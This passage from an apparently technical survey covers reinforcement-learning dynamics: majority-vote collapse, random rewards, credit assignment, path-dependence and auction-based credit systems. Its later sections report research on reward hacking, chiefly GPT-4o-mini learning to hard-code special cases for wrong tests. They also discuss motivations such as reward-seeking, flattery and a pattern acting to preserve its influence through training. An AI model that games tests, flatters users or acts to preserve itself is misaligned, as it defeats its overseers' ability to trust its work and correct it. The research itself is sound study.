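Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during training. Pooled over three models, performance got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the 0.7% excludes improvement on partly solved problems. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy rose from 44% to 52%, although it got worse on 54% of the problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

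Lin and colleagues describe a window early in training when the correct answer can still win the majority vote. Among the MATH-500 problems on which Llama got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes, but almost none in the final third of training. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected these problems by their final results. But the high early figure shows that training destroyed many correct majorities, rather than just failing to create them.

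A drop in the rate at which the winning answer changes between steps is a warning sign that can be measured without an answer key. On MATH-500, 41% of Llama's responses were correct while this flip rate was high, and 3% were correct after it collapsed.

### Why wrong votes can still give the right update

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong majorities on new problems became right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would explain. This contrasts with the results above, which suggest that majority vote can only strengthen the answer a model already prefers. They attribute the difference to each training step combining many questions. On the models they measured, with 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

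Correct updates for different questions tend to point in a common direction, presumably because the same skills help with many problems. The errors that wrong labels introduce point in different directions and mostly cancel. Suppose a fraction ε of the B questions have wrong labels, and the correct updates for different questions have an average alignment ρ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If the errors have no common direction and are individually as large as the correct updates, the size of their total relative to the correct total is about

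√(ε / (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

With 30% wrong labels and an alignment of 0.02, the ratio is 0.55 for a single question but 0.22 for a batch of 256. If the errors were as well aligned as the correct updates, the ratio would stay above 0.3 at any batch size.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority-vote rewards with the update from true answers, using identical responses from five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true-answer update, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

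They also tested the explanation directly by flipping some of the true rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same fraction by a rule based on response length, applied to every question, destroyed it. The number of wrong rewards therefore matters less than whether the errors push the model the same way.

The comparison covered only questions with both right and wrong responses, 164 of the 256 in the main model's first batch. If every response is wrong, the true reward gives no update, but majority vote still strengthens the most common mistake. Wilson and colleagues also found the equivalence only locally, at each checkpoint they examined, and training on true answers still ended with correct majority answers on more new problems.

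A policy can therefore lock in on particular questions even when its updates are good on average. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Liao and colleagues trained on it for 80 passes. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction begins to dominate at about 37 to 50 questions, and they expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions. Hwang and colleagues trained on single questions, so there were no other questions to cancel the errors. When 64 questions shared the same weights, the initial leader won 68% of the races, compared with 83% without sharing.

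However, a large and varied set of questions does not fully protect against collapse. Answering 0 is the same mistake on every question, so the updates that reinforce it add up instead of cancelling. He et al. found that training on small sets avoided collapse even when every initial majority was wrong. This may be because the model can reach agreement on a few questions by learning a separate answer to each, while on a large set it is easier to learn one answer for everything. If so, training on a small set might teach the model wrong answers to those questions but would leave its general ability intact.

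### Evidence from outside the vote

The most direct remedy is to check answers independently of their popularity. In Liao and colleagues' method, a language model turns each response's calculation into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, that response gets extra weight in the vote.

Suppose that in the two-answer example, the check confirms every correct answer and no wrong ones, and each confirmed answer counts double. The correct answer then needs only two of the five responses to win. Its chance of winning rises from 32% to 66%, so training would now tend to strengthen it.

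Real checks are much less reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed were correct, but giving those responses extra weight still beat plain majority vote for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the responses that failed made results worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 with the checks and 15.8% without them, but on the easier MATH-500 the checks raised its score only from 73.0% to 74.6%.

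*JURY-RL* (2026) rewards the majority answer only after the proof checker Lean has verified it. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers, averaging, for example, 35.40 against 35.56 over nine benchmarks. The model also kept producing varied answers, whereas under majority vote it quickly settled on one. When no proof succeeded, rewarding the majority anyway scored 6.1 points below the method's own fallback rule and worse than plain majority vote, while giving no reward scored only 1.3 points below the fallback rule.

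Other remedies use only the model's own responses. Lin and colleagues reduce rewards while the flip rate is high, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates once a disputed question has settled. With these changes, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse fell from 60% to 28%, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards answers that are neither common nor rare, because their correctness is hardest to predict, and balances the rewarded and unrewarded examples.

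Yang and colleagues reduce the updates for questions whose responses have become too uniform, and weight the votes by the model's confidence. Their best version raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over three benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.8%, compared with 78.7% for training on true answers. Such methods can slow the loss of a correct minority, but they can't distinguish it from a wrong one. A few true labels can help more if the trainer chooses them well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the trainer targeted them, but not when it picked them at random.

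### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards, which ignore the model's answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

When rewards are random, every component has zero merit, so a plain policy gradient should only make the components' influence drift by chance. Three explanations for the improvement are clipping, memorised test questions and the strength of the starting model.

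Clipping limits how far an update can change the probability of a token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A typical limit removes the incentive to raise a probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 5% reaches this limit at 6%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Shao and colleagues proposed that this strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which for Qwen include an effective habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. If so, the habit gained influence because it was common, and accuracy rose because the habit happened to be effective.

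Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at most about one-seventeenth the size of the rest of the update.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment. The rest of the update is random and tends to cancel out, so a consistent bias one-seventeenth as large could add up to as much after about 300 steps. But a bias from clipping can't explain gains in runs without clipping. The bias does seem to affect variety, since the model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it.

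The evidence for memorisation is strong on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which models were given the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random updates may therefore have made it easier for Qwen to produce answers that were already in its training data.

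Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength matters more than memorisation. A stronger model derived from Llama also improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same test questions, did not improve to the same extent. This suggests that memorisation is not sufficient. However, they report that both the Llama model's starting model and its teacher model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so memorisation can't be ruled out for the Llama model.

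Their theory is that random rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. If n of G responses are correct, the correct responses lose an average of n(G − n)/G in total advantage compared with accurate rewards. For 16 responses, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are. But the loss is also 3 when only 4 are correct, and it always equals the entire advantage that accurate rewards would give. The theory can help explain why strong models are more stable, but it doesn't identify a source of improvement.

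Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add evidence from synthetic arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorised from a published test. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more specialised material. Both were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version wrote the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version wrote them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The later version gained more from the same responses in both cases, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains.

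In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random updates can make existing skills easier to use, provided the prompt elicits those skills.

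The best runs exaggerate the typical effect of random rewards. With responses from the earlier version, one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test score uses information about correctness that the random rewards don't contain.

Random rewards can even raise accuracy on average. Suppose the program habit has a 20% share of control, and random rewards raise or lower its logit relative to that of prose by 1, with equal probability. Its share becomes 40% or 8%, an average of 24%. Since programs are more accurate, average accuracy rises slightly, even though the random reward favors neither habit. A habit that starts with more than half the control loses share on average instead. This may account for some of the average gain in models that begin with low accuracy, but it can't explain why a model that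 is usually right would improve.

The cause was still in dispute in late 2026. Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Experiments with clipping switched off are evidence that clipping is not a necessary cause, and the results on synthetic problems show that memorised test questions are not necessary either. Memorisation still probably explains part of the original result on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the most plausible common factor is skills the starting model has but does not use, but they do not establish why random updates bring those skills out.

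### When control counts as merit

A useful test of whether a reward depends on what the policy already does is whether two components would swap outcomes if they swapped starting shares. With an answer key, the program habit should eventually beat the prose habit, whichever starts with the larger share. Under majority vote, whichever of two answers starts at 60% tends to win, whether or not it is correct. When the two start almost level, chance decides which one wins, and the reward then treats that answer as correct. The collapse to answering 0 also passes this test, because a habit of always answering 1 would have earned just as much.

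Large, varied batches produce gains in a different way. A wrong answer can be the most common answer to its own question and still become less likely, because updates from other questions strengthen the skills that produce correct answers. Rewarding the model's most common answers is then close to training on correct answers.

Random rewards give no component an advantage on average, so a habit that grows in one run may shrink in the next. If clipping consistently favoured common habits, training on random rewards would show that a component can gain reinforcement by controlling actions even when those actions are no better than the alternatives. But gains also occur without clipping, which is evidence against this bias being their main explanation.

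## Patterns that gain credit for actions they did not improve

The second premise of the argument for control was that an update strengthens the components that produced the action. Even when a reward is accurate and comes from outside the policy, it is a single number for a whole answer. Many components were active while the policy produced that answer, and some may not have contributed to its success.

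### Cause, agreement and accompaniment

Suppose the policy gets an arithmetic problem right because one component makes it run a program. A second component, which recalls the results of familiar sums, favoured the same answer but did not produce it. A third makes the policy end its answers with the word "Therefore", which has no effect on whether they are right. Researchers who build economies of competing rules use the term "parasites" for components like the third, which gain credit without improving the answer.

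A policy gradient reinforces a component for agreeing with a rewarded action as much as for causing it, because the component's responsibility depends only on the components' shares of control and the probabilities they gave the action. Suppose components A and B each have 30% of the control and go left with probability 0.9, while C has 40% and goes left with probability 0.2. The policy then goes left 62% of the time. If left earns a reward of 1, A and B each have a responsibility of 0.435, so the update raises both logits by 0.135, whichever of them made the choice. This equal credit is reasonable, since either would have earned the same reward. It matters only if A and B act differently in situations that training does not cover.

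A pattern that only accompanies rewarded actions gains no reinforcement on average. If half of all answers end with "Therefore", regardless of the method or the result, a right answer with that ending raises the ending's logit by 0.5 and a right answer without it lowers the logit by 0.5, so the updates cancel on average. More generally, the average update to any weight is proportional to how much a small change in that weight would affect the policy's expected reward.

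But this rule averages over all situations in training and all actions the policy might take, and it assumes on-policy training. A component can therefore gain control in a situation where it does harm, or gain it by chance or because the training data did not come from the policy being trained.

### A preference for the action that usually works

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analyse a policy that should choose between two actions according to its context. In context 1, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In context 2, the rewards are the other way round. The policy sees the two rewards, z₁ and z₂, before it acts, and takes action 1 with probability

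σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂)

where σ is the two-action version of the softmax. The weights w₁ and w₂ let the policy respond to the context. The biases b₁ and b₂ express a general preference for one action, the same in both contexts.

Let ρ be the fraction of training episodes in context 1, and let m₁ and m₂ be the log-odds of the better action in each context. Under REINFORCE, b₁ rises on average at the rate

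0.2 · [ρ σ′(m₁) − (1 − ρ) σ′(m₂)]

and b₂ falls at the same rate. The slope σ′ is largest when the policy is undecided. If all the parameters start at zero, the rate is 0.05(2ρ − 1), which is zero when the contexts are equally common and positive when context 1 is more common.

When the policy correctly takes action 1 in context 1, the update strengthens both its response to the context (the weights) and its general preference for that action (the biases), since both favored it. The biases account for about 79% of the resulting gain in log-odds and the weights for 21%, so most of the credit for a choice that suited the context goes to a preference that is the same in every context.

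When 80% of episodes are in context 1, the log-odds of the better action in context 2 initially fall at 0.074 per unit of time, almost as fast as those in context 1 rise. After Chen and colleagues ran 800,000 updates at a step size of 0.02, the general preference still outweighed the evidence in context 2. By their equations, the policy would then take the better action there only about 0.03% of the time. They prove that the policy eventually learns to respond correctly in both contexts, but the same equations imply that this would take more than 10¹⁵ updates at that step size.

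The sampled runs closely followed the exact average, so chance did not cause this delay. The policy gradient does increase the reward. Always taking action 1 earns 0.56 in training, compared with 0.5 at the start and 0.6 for the best policy, so the general preference for action 1 quickly gains most of the available reward. This preference has positive merit over training as a whole but negative merit in context 2. If the contexts became equally common after training, always taking action 1 would earn only 0.5.

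Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training, can make the preference permanent. The network needs large weights to separate two such similar contexts, and the decay keeps them from growing that large. In Chen and colleagues' calculations with weight decay, policies trained on one context at least 70% of the time strongly favoured the same action in both contexts. When that share was 60%, a policy's results barely depended on the mixture of contexts used to test it.

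The two contexts in this model differ only slightly, which favours the general preference. A network that could easily tell the contexts apart would be less likely to develop one. Still, the model shows why balanced training tasks matter. In one of the games Chen and colleagues used to train language models, an agent crosses a frozen lake by choosing among four unlabelled moves. Each environment assigns the moves to directions at random, so no move is best overall and the agent has to work out what each one does.

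### Style that the reward ignores

The average update for "Therefore" is zero, but training consists of individual updates. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such features in a simple classifier. The classifier reads a prompt, represented by a vector x, and outputs one of 2M tokens. Half of the tokens express one answer and half express the other, so the tokens in each half differ only in style. For example, "4" and "four" are the same answer to 2 + 2. The reward is 1 for any token that expresses the right answer and 0 otherwise.

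Each token has its own list of weights, and its score for a prompt is the product of those weights with x. Liang and colleagues split each list into the average for all tokens with the same meaning and a remainder, which they call style. An exact policy gradient changes the weights of token a by

η · π(a) · (R(a) − R̄) · x

where η is the step size and R̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If all the tokens with the same meaning start out equally likely, they get identical updates, because they have the same probability and the same reward. The style part therefore stays at exactly zero.

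REINFORCE samples a token instead of averaging over all of them. If the sampled token is right, its style part changes by η(1 − 1/M)x, while that of every other token with the same meaning changes by −ηx/M. With six tokens per meaning, these changes are +0.83ηx and −0.17ηx. They average to zero over the possible samples, but no single rewarded sample leaves style unchanged. The expected squared size of the change is

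η² · P · (1 − 1/M) · ‖x‖²

where P is the probability of a right answer.

After the first such step, the average is also no longer zero. The exact update is proportional to π(a), so on a similar prompt, a token that has become more common by chance gains faster than equally good tokens, as long as the policy still makes mistakes. Components X and Y separated in the same way, although they were equally good. Udell expected random jitters that coincide with a reward to fade because they are about as likely to lead to punishment. In this model, however, nothing pushes a stylistic habit back to zero, and early chance differences tend to grow.

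Averaging over K sampled tokens for each prompt divides the variance of a step by K. Liang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 1,024 in simulations of a policy learning eight tasks in turn. With more samples, the amount the policy forgot of earlier tasks came closer to the amount it forgot with exact gradients. Errors in the reward produced changes in style when the reward was reversed for single tokens at random, but not when it was reversed for every token at once, because tokens with the same meaning still earned the same reward.

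A change of style can eventually change the answers. The classifier outputs the token with the highest score, so a strongly favoured wording of one answer can outscore every wording of the other, even when the other answer is right. Liang and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher. There, the average change to a token's score is proportional to how often the teacher uses the token minus how often the model does. The teacher's preferred wording therefore shifts the scores in a consistent direction, on top of any random drift.

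In one calculation, the model began with perfect accuracy on two tasks and then imitated a teacher who always answered correctly but strongly preferred one wording of one answer. Its error rate rose to 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one. After much longer training, the rates fell to 1.25% and 1.81%, but the preference for the wording remained. Under the exact policy gradient, both error rates stayed at zero. The calculation used single-token answers and a linear model, but it shows a simple reason why the source of training examples matters, which is that imitating correct answers from a source with different habits also strengthens those habits.

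### Reasoning that accompanies correct answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ran an experiment of this kind on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it into the code.

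They first generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used another language model to filter out remaining hacks, and removed two or three more by hand. They then trained the model on the remaining 146 examples without the instruction and tested it on new problems of the same type.

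Although every solution in the training data was honest, the model hacked significantly more than before training. It hacked nearly as much as a model that had trained only on hacks with the instruction left in place. Hacking fell when the model trained on the honest solutions with the instruction left in place.

The reasoning in the training data suggests why. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test, but then wrote the correct code.

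Supervised fine-tuning moves the frequency of a reasoning pattern toward its frequency in the training examples, which can explain both results. Without the instruction, the model would presumably have thought about passing tests less often than such thoughts appeared in the examples, so training made them more common. With the instruction, the examples were the model's own output with the hacks removed. This filtering would also make reasoning that tends to lead to hacks rarer than in the model's usual output, so training should weaken it.

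Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The effect is therefore unlikely to be purely "subliminal", a term for traits that pass between models through data with no apparent connection to the trait, since such transfer seems to need a shared starting model. It makes sense that the effect depends on how much a model hacked beforehand, because a model that already thinks about hacking has less to learn from the reasoning in the examples and more from their honest solutions.

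Turner took the result as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and not only the outcome. A commenter pointed out that this combines two claims. Training on a line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write that reasoning again. But it may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the words, because the update favours whatever change makes those words most likely, which could involve a different computation. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning but largely does not test the claim about hidden computations.

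Several commenters also noted that nobody had trained a model on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible for the effect. Another suggestion was that the filter itself selects for odd examples, in which the model talks about hacking on problems that offer little opportunity for it. The sample was small, and Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

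The comparison between the two training runs matters most for the argument about control. The accompanying reasoning gained influence when the examples came from a model given different instructions, but when they came from the model under its own instruction, accurate selection reduced hacking, as the average credit formula would predict.

### When reward-seeking spreads across environments

A line of thought can also be more than a bystander, if it improves some of the answers it accompanies. *Physics of RL* models how one such pattern might spread. In its model, an attempt at a task is reward-seeking if the system reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. The alternative is to rely on local skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment and may not work elsewhere. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s the average reward of such attempts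 and l that of the others, the expected reward is

p·s + (1 − p)·l

The skill gap is s − l. The pattern's average credit in a single environment is p(1 − p)(s − l) by the credit formula for the mixture model, so the pattern gains influence when the gap is positive.

But the gap can close, because both kinds of attempt improve with practice. The learnability of each is how quickly its skill improves for a given amount of use. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and local skill does not catch up too soon. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough. In both cases p starts small, so almost all the practice goes to local skill at first.

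Transfer can overcome this disadvantage. If the system reasons about reward more often in one environment, it also does so somewhat more often in others. Suppose there are 100 similar environments, and half of the increase in each carries over to every other one. The pattern then grows about 50 times as fast in each environment as it would from training in that environment alone. If local skills transfer poorly, they improve no faster than before, and the pattern has time to spread before the gap closes.

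Reward-seeking therefore ends up dominant only when the number of environments reaches a minimum, called the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies it by roughly the same factor. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave the same kind of relationship, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

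In this model, diversity multiplies a pattern's advantage over local skill but can't create one. If reward-seeking reasoning merely accompanied good answers without improving them, the skill gap would be zero, and 100 environments would give it no more average credit than one. But transfer can strengthen a pattern in environments where it does worse than local skill. Suppose a pattern has the same share in ten environments, earns 0.1 more than local skill in nine of them and 0.1 less in the tenth, and passes on half of each gain. In the tenth, the other nine contribute 9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, which outweighs the local contribution of −0.1. The pattern gains control there because of its results elsewhere, much as the general preference for action 1 took over in context 2.

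The model's numbers are not forecasts, and its author warns against taking the details seriously. A commenter objected that the model ignores how hard it is to acquire a skill. If reward-seeking attempts depended on local skill anyway, improving that skill might be easier than learning the additional reasoning. The author proposes building language models with known skill gaps, fine-tuning them to raise the starting frequency of reward-seeking, and checking whether training on more environments lowers the starting frequency that reward-seeking needs to win.

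### Different motivations for the same behaviour

Reward-seeking is one of several candidates for what drives a trained system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* introduced the behavioural selection account, which treats a motivation as a pattern that influences actions and examines which patterns would take actions in training that lead to their own continued influence. The account's causal graph traces a pattern's actions through their consequences, such as a high reward, to the pattern's influence on behaviour after training. A 2026 clarification by the same author updated the graph and made it more concrete.

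Several different motivations do well by this standard. Suppose a coding model earns high rewards partly by writing the expected test results directly into its code. It might do this because it wants a high reward, or because it wants to appear successful to the user. It might also have separate habits, such as copying in test results and flattering the user, that involve no concern with reward. If each version behaves the same way throughout training, each earns the same reward. A pattern that could foresee how training would change the policy might also behave this way to keep its influence.

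Each motivation favored the rewarded action, so the actions in training can't determine which motivation ends up in control. But the motivations could lead to different actions later. A system that wants reward might find new ways to get it when they become available, whereas a collection of habits would probably continue with the old ones.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "implicit priors" for the properties that decide between equally successful motivations. One is simplicity. A single goal that applies in every context might have an advantage over many narrow habits because training reinforces it in more circumstances. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion through transfer, but only for patterns that improve performance on average. How common each motivation was before training may also influence which one prevails.

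The account barely covers changes that do not come from selection on behaviour. In the 2026 clarification, its author calls reflection and deliberation an important omission and says they might be the main cause of AI motivations. A system that thinks about its own aims may revise them, regardless of what training reinforced. The author also expects cultural processes to matter once AI systems have better memory, communicate more and have more control over their own learning. The analogy is with human motives that owe more to culture than to the environment in which humans evolved.

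### How much depends on the starting point

If several patterns earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start may come to dominate simply because training reinforced it first and most often. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Proponents of shard theory emphasise this path-dependence, while others expect training to favour simple or high-reward solutions from most starting points. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* called the degree of path-dependence one of the most interesting questions that shard theory raises.

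Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that reinforcement learning is path-dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on the model's state before training. One of its models has three patterns of thought. An ineffective pattern usually fails the task. An aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one behaves badly in new situations. The more common of the two successful patterns comes to dominate, and the training curves look identical either way.

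The effect can be large under the mixture model's rule for tied components. Suppose the ineffective pattern starts with 80% of the control, the aligned pattern with 12% and the misaligned pattern with 8%. By the time the ineffective pattern has fallen to 2%, the aligned pattern has about 84% and the misaligned pattern 14%. Swapping the starting shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns swaps their final shares without changing the reward at any step. When actions are sampled, even patterns that start with equal shares can diverge, and which one gains more control varies from run to run.

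The effect is weaker when rewards differ, because the starting point then determines only which solution the policy learns first. Geodesic also considers a policy that can do a task faithfully and succeed 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. If the hack is rare at first, the policy learns the faithful solution, then switches to the hack with enough further training. Even when the hack was rare at first, some policies in sampled runs found it early and settled on it.

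*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a 2026 theoretical paper on language-model training, reaches a different conclusion about ties, finding that reinforcement learning ends with a balanced spread of probability over the correct answers. The results may be compatible, because exact gradients keep equally good answers equally likely if they start that way, as in the classifier of Liang and colleagues. They would still lead readers to expect different outcomes when the starting probabilities are unequal.

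The experimental evidence is mixed. *EASE-KV* (2026) describes a policy that learns to allocate a language model's memory. When training began from one starting point, the policy chose the setting 0 in 85% of cases and reached an accuracy of 75.5%. When it was trained from scratch, it chose −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%. The two runs reached similar accuracy with very different choices of setting, as path-dependence predicts, but two runs are too few to separate the effect of the starting point from chance.

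The models of Alice and Bob show that a policy's starting point has limited influence on whether training selects it. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained the same mixture on B questions instead of A questions, training selected Bob, and accuracy on A questions collapsed. The training questions determined the winner because one character did much better on them than the other. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes this as a change in which policy the model expresses, while the underlying policies may stay the same.

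OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether tendencies learned before reinforcement learning survive it in a larger model. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on stories about AI systems that take misaligned actions. The model became less aligned in situations close to those in the stories, but this effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. Members of Geodesic Research have argued for shaping models before reinforcement learning, but the organization also acknowledges that this approach alone is not enough under the training that companies actually use.

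These results are evidence against strong path-dependence, but they are not decisive. Reasoning training may have rewarded other patterns more, rather than rewarding them all equally. Also, a pattern's disappearance on one set of tests does not show which of several equally rewarded motivations replaced it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a larger scale. They compared agents trained on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks, testing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identify salient features as one driver of the agents' behaviour. If so, the outcome depends on which features are easiest to notice as well as on the order of training.

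Part of the disagreement may be about timescale. Suppose a pattern with 90% of the control earns 0.01 less reward than its only rival. By the formula for two components, the rival needs about 660 units of time to reach half the control, or 66,000 updates at a step size of 0.01. Someone studying the long run would conclude that the better pattern takes over, even though the original pattern would still have most of the control after 10,000 updates.

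Geodesic proposes a direct test in which researchers would fine-tune several copies of a model to show a harmless habit, such as calling code bugs "goblins", each in a different fraction of its attempts. They would then train every copy with the same reinforcement learning, using a reward that ignores the habit, and compare how often each copy shows it before and after. For habits that training opposes, a commenter on the perfect-labels experiment suggested taking the model that learned to hack, continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning that always filters out hacks, and seeing whether the hacking persists.

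## Auctions in which components pay for control

In the training methods described so far, components act for free. In an older family of designs, they bid at auction for the right to act and pay from their wealth. A component that keeps earning less than it pays for control gets poorer until it can no longer outbid its rivals.

### The price of acting

Suppose two rules compete to act in a certain state. One bids 8 and would earn 5, and the other bids 6 and would earn 7. The first rule wins the auction, pays 8, earns 5 and so loses 3. If it started with 20 and can't bid more than it has, it will be down to 5 after five auctions. The second rule then wins with its bid of 6 and gains 1 each time it acts.

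If control were free, the first rule would win every auction and gain 5 each time, while the second would never act. Any rule that earned anything would have a reason to bid as high as possible.

Charging for control resembles subtracting a baseline, since a component gains only if its reward exceeds the price. But a policy gradient subtracts the same baseline for every component, whereas an auction subtracts each component's own bid. Competition drives the price up. A third rule that earns 7 could win control by bidding 6.5, and a fourth by bidding 6.9. A rule that has to bid its full expected reward only breaks even, so controlling more actions no longer increases its wealth.

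In the arithmetic case, if each habit bid its average reward, the program habit would win the first auction even if it started with a 1% share of control. A plain policy gradient would take about 18,000 updates to raise that share to half. The auction is faster because the bids already show which habit has the higher average reward, while a policy gradient has to extract that comparison from samples. However, it is difficult to make the bids accurate.

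### Parasites and property rights

The first designs of this kind were the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, describes how they work. Each classifier is a rule that can post a message on a shared list when its condition holds. Some messages cause actions in the outside world. Classifiers whose conditions hold bid according to their strength, a number that serves as their wealth. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids to the classifiers that set up the conditions for them.

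This payment scheme, the bucket brigade, credits early steps in a chain of actions when only the last step earns a reward. In the example above, the winner would pay whichever rule had produced the state, and that rule could profit without earning any reward itself.

According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, parasites grew rich from these payments by activating useful rules without contributing anything. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) adds that many classifiers were active at once and usually shared any reward, so a classifier could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm. Suppose an action earns 6, the rule that chose it bid 5, and a bystander bid 2. If they split the reward equally, the bystander gains 1 and the useful rule loses 2, so the useful rule eventually goes bankrupt. Some researchers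 gave up on crediting single rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance.

Holland's system could also create money from nothing, so a rule could get richer without being paid for its work. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs conserved credit. Agents could pay one another, but their total wealth changed only through outside rewards and consumption. Kwee and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, note that agents in one of these designs could still steal money from others and spend it in ways that did not benefit the system as a whole.

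Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added property rights. The winner of each auction owns the whole world until the next one. Only the owner can act or collect rewards, and the owner also receives the next winner's bid. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum writes that the aim is for a new agent to enter the market only if it is worth more than its direct competitors. Baum and Durdanovic's reasoning is that if trades conserve money and every agent accepts only profitable trades, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the total reward that comes in from outside.

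They tested the design on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system had to copy the first stack onto the second by moving blocks among the other stacks, and it earned a reward only for declaring itself finished when the copy was correct. The agents were short programs, random at first. Rich agents made mutated copies of themselves, and the system removed agents whose wealth fell below their starting capital.

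The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block targets, using hundreds of agents in sequence. In this run, the agents could call a hand-written function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without it, the system solved puzzles with targets of about 50 blocks. A neural network trained with a standard method on an easier version of the puzzle managed four blocks without the function and eight with it.

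When Baum and Durdanovic instead chose the winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. They attribute this to the loss of property rights, since outbidding everyone else no longer guaranteed that an owner would keep the world. Random choice, which a policy gradient needs to sample alternatives, therefore stopped this auction from working. Cooperation also disappeared whenever a bug or a design choice let agents create money.

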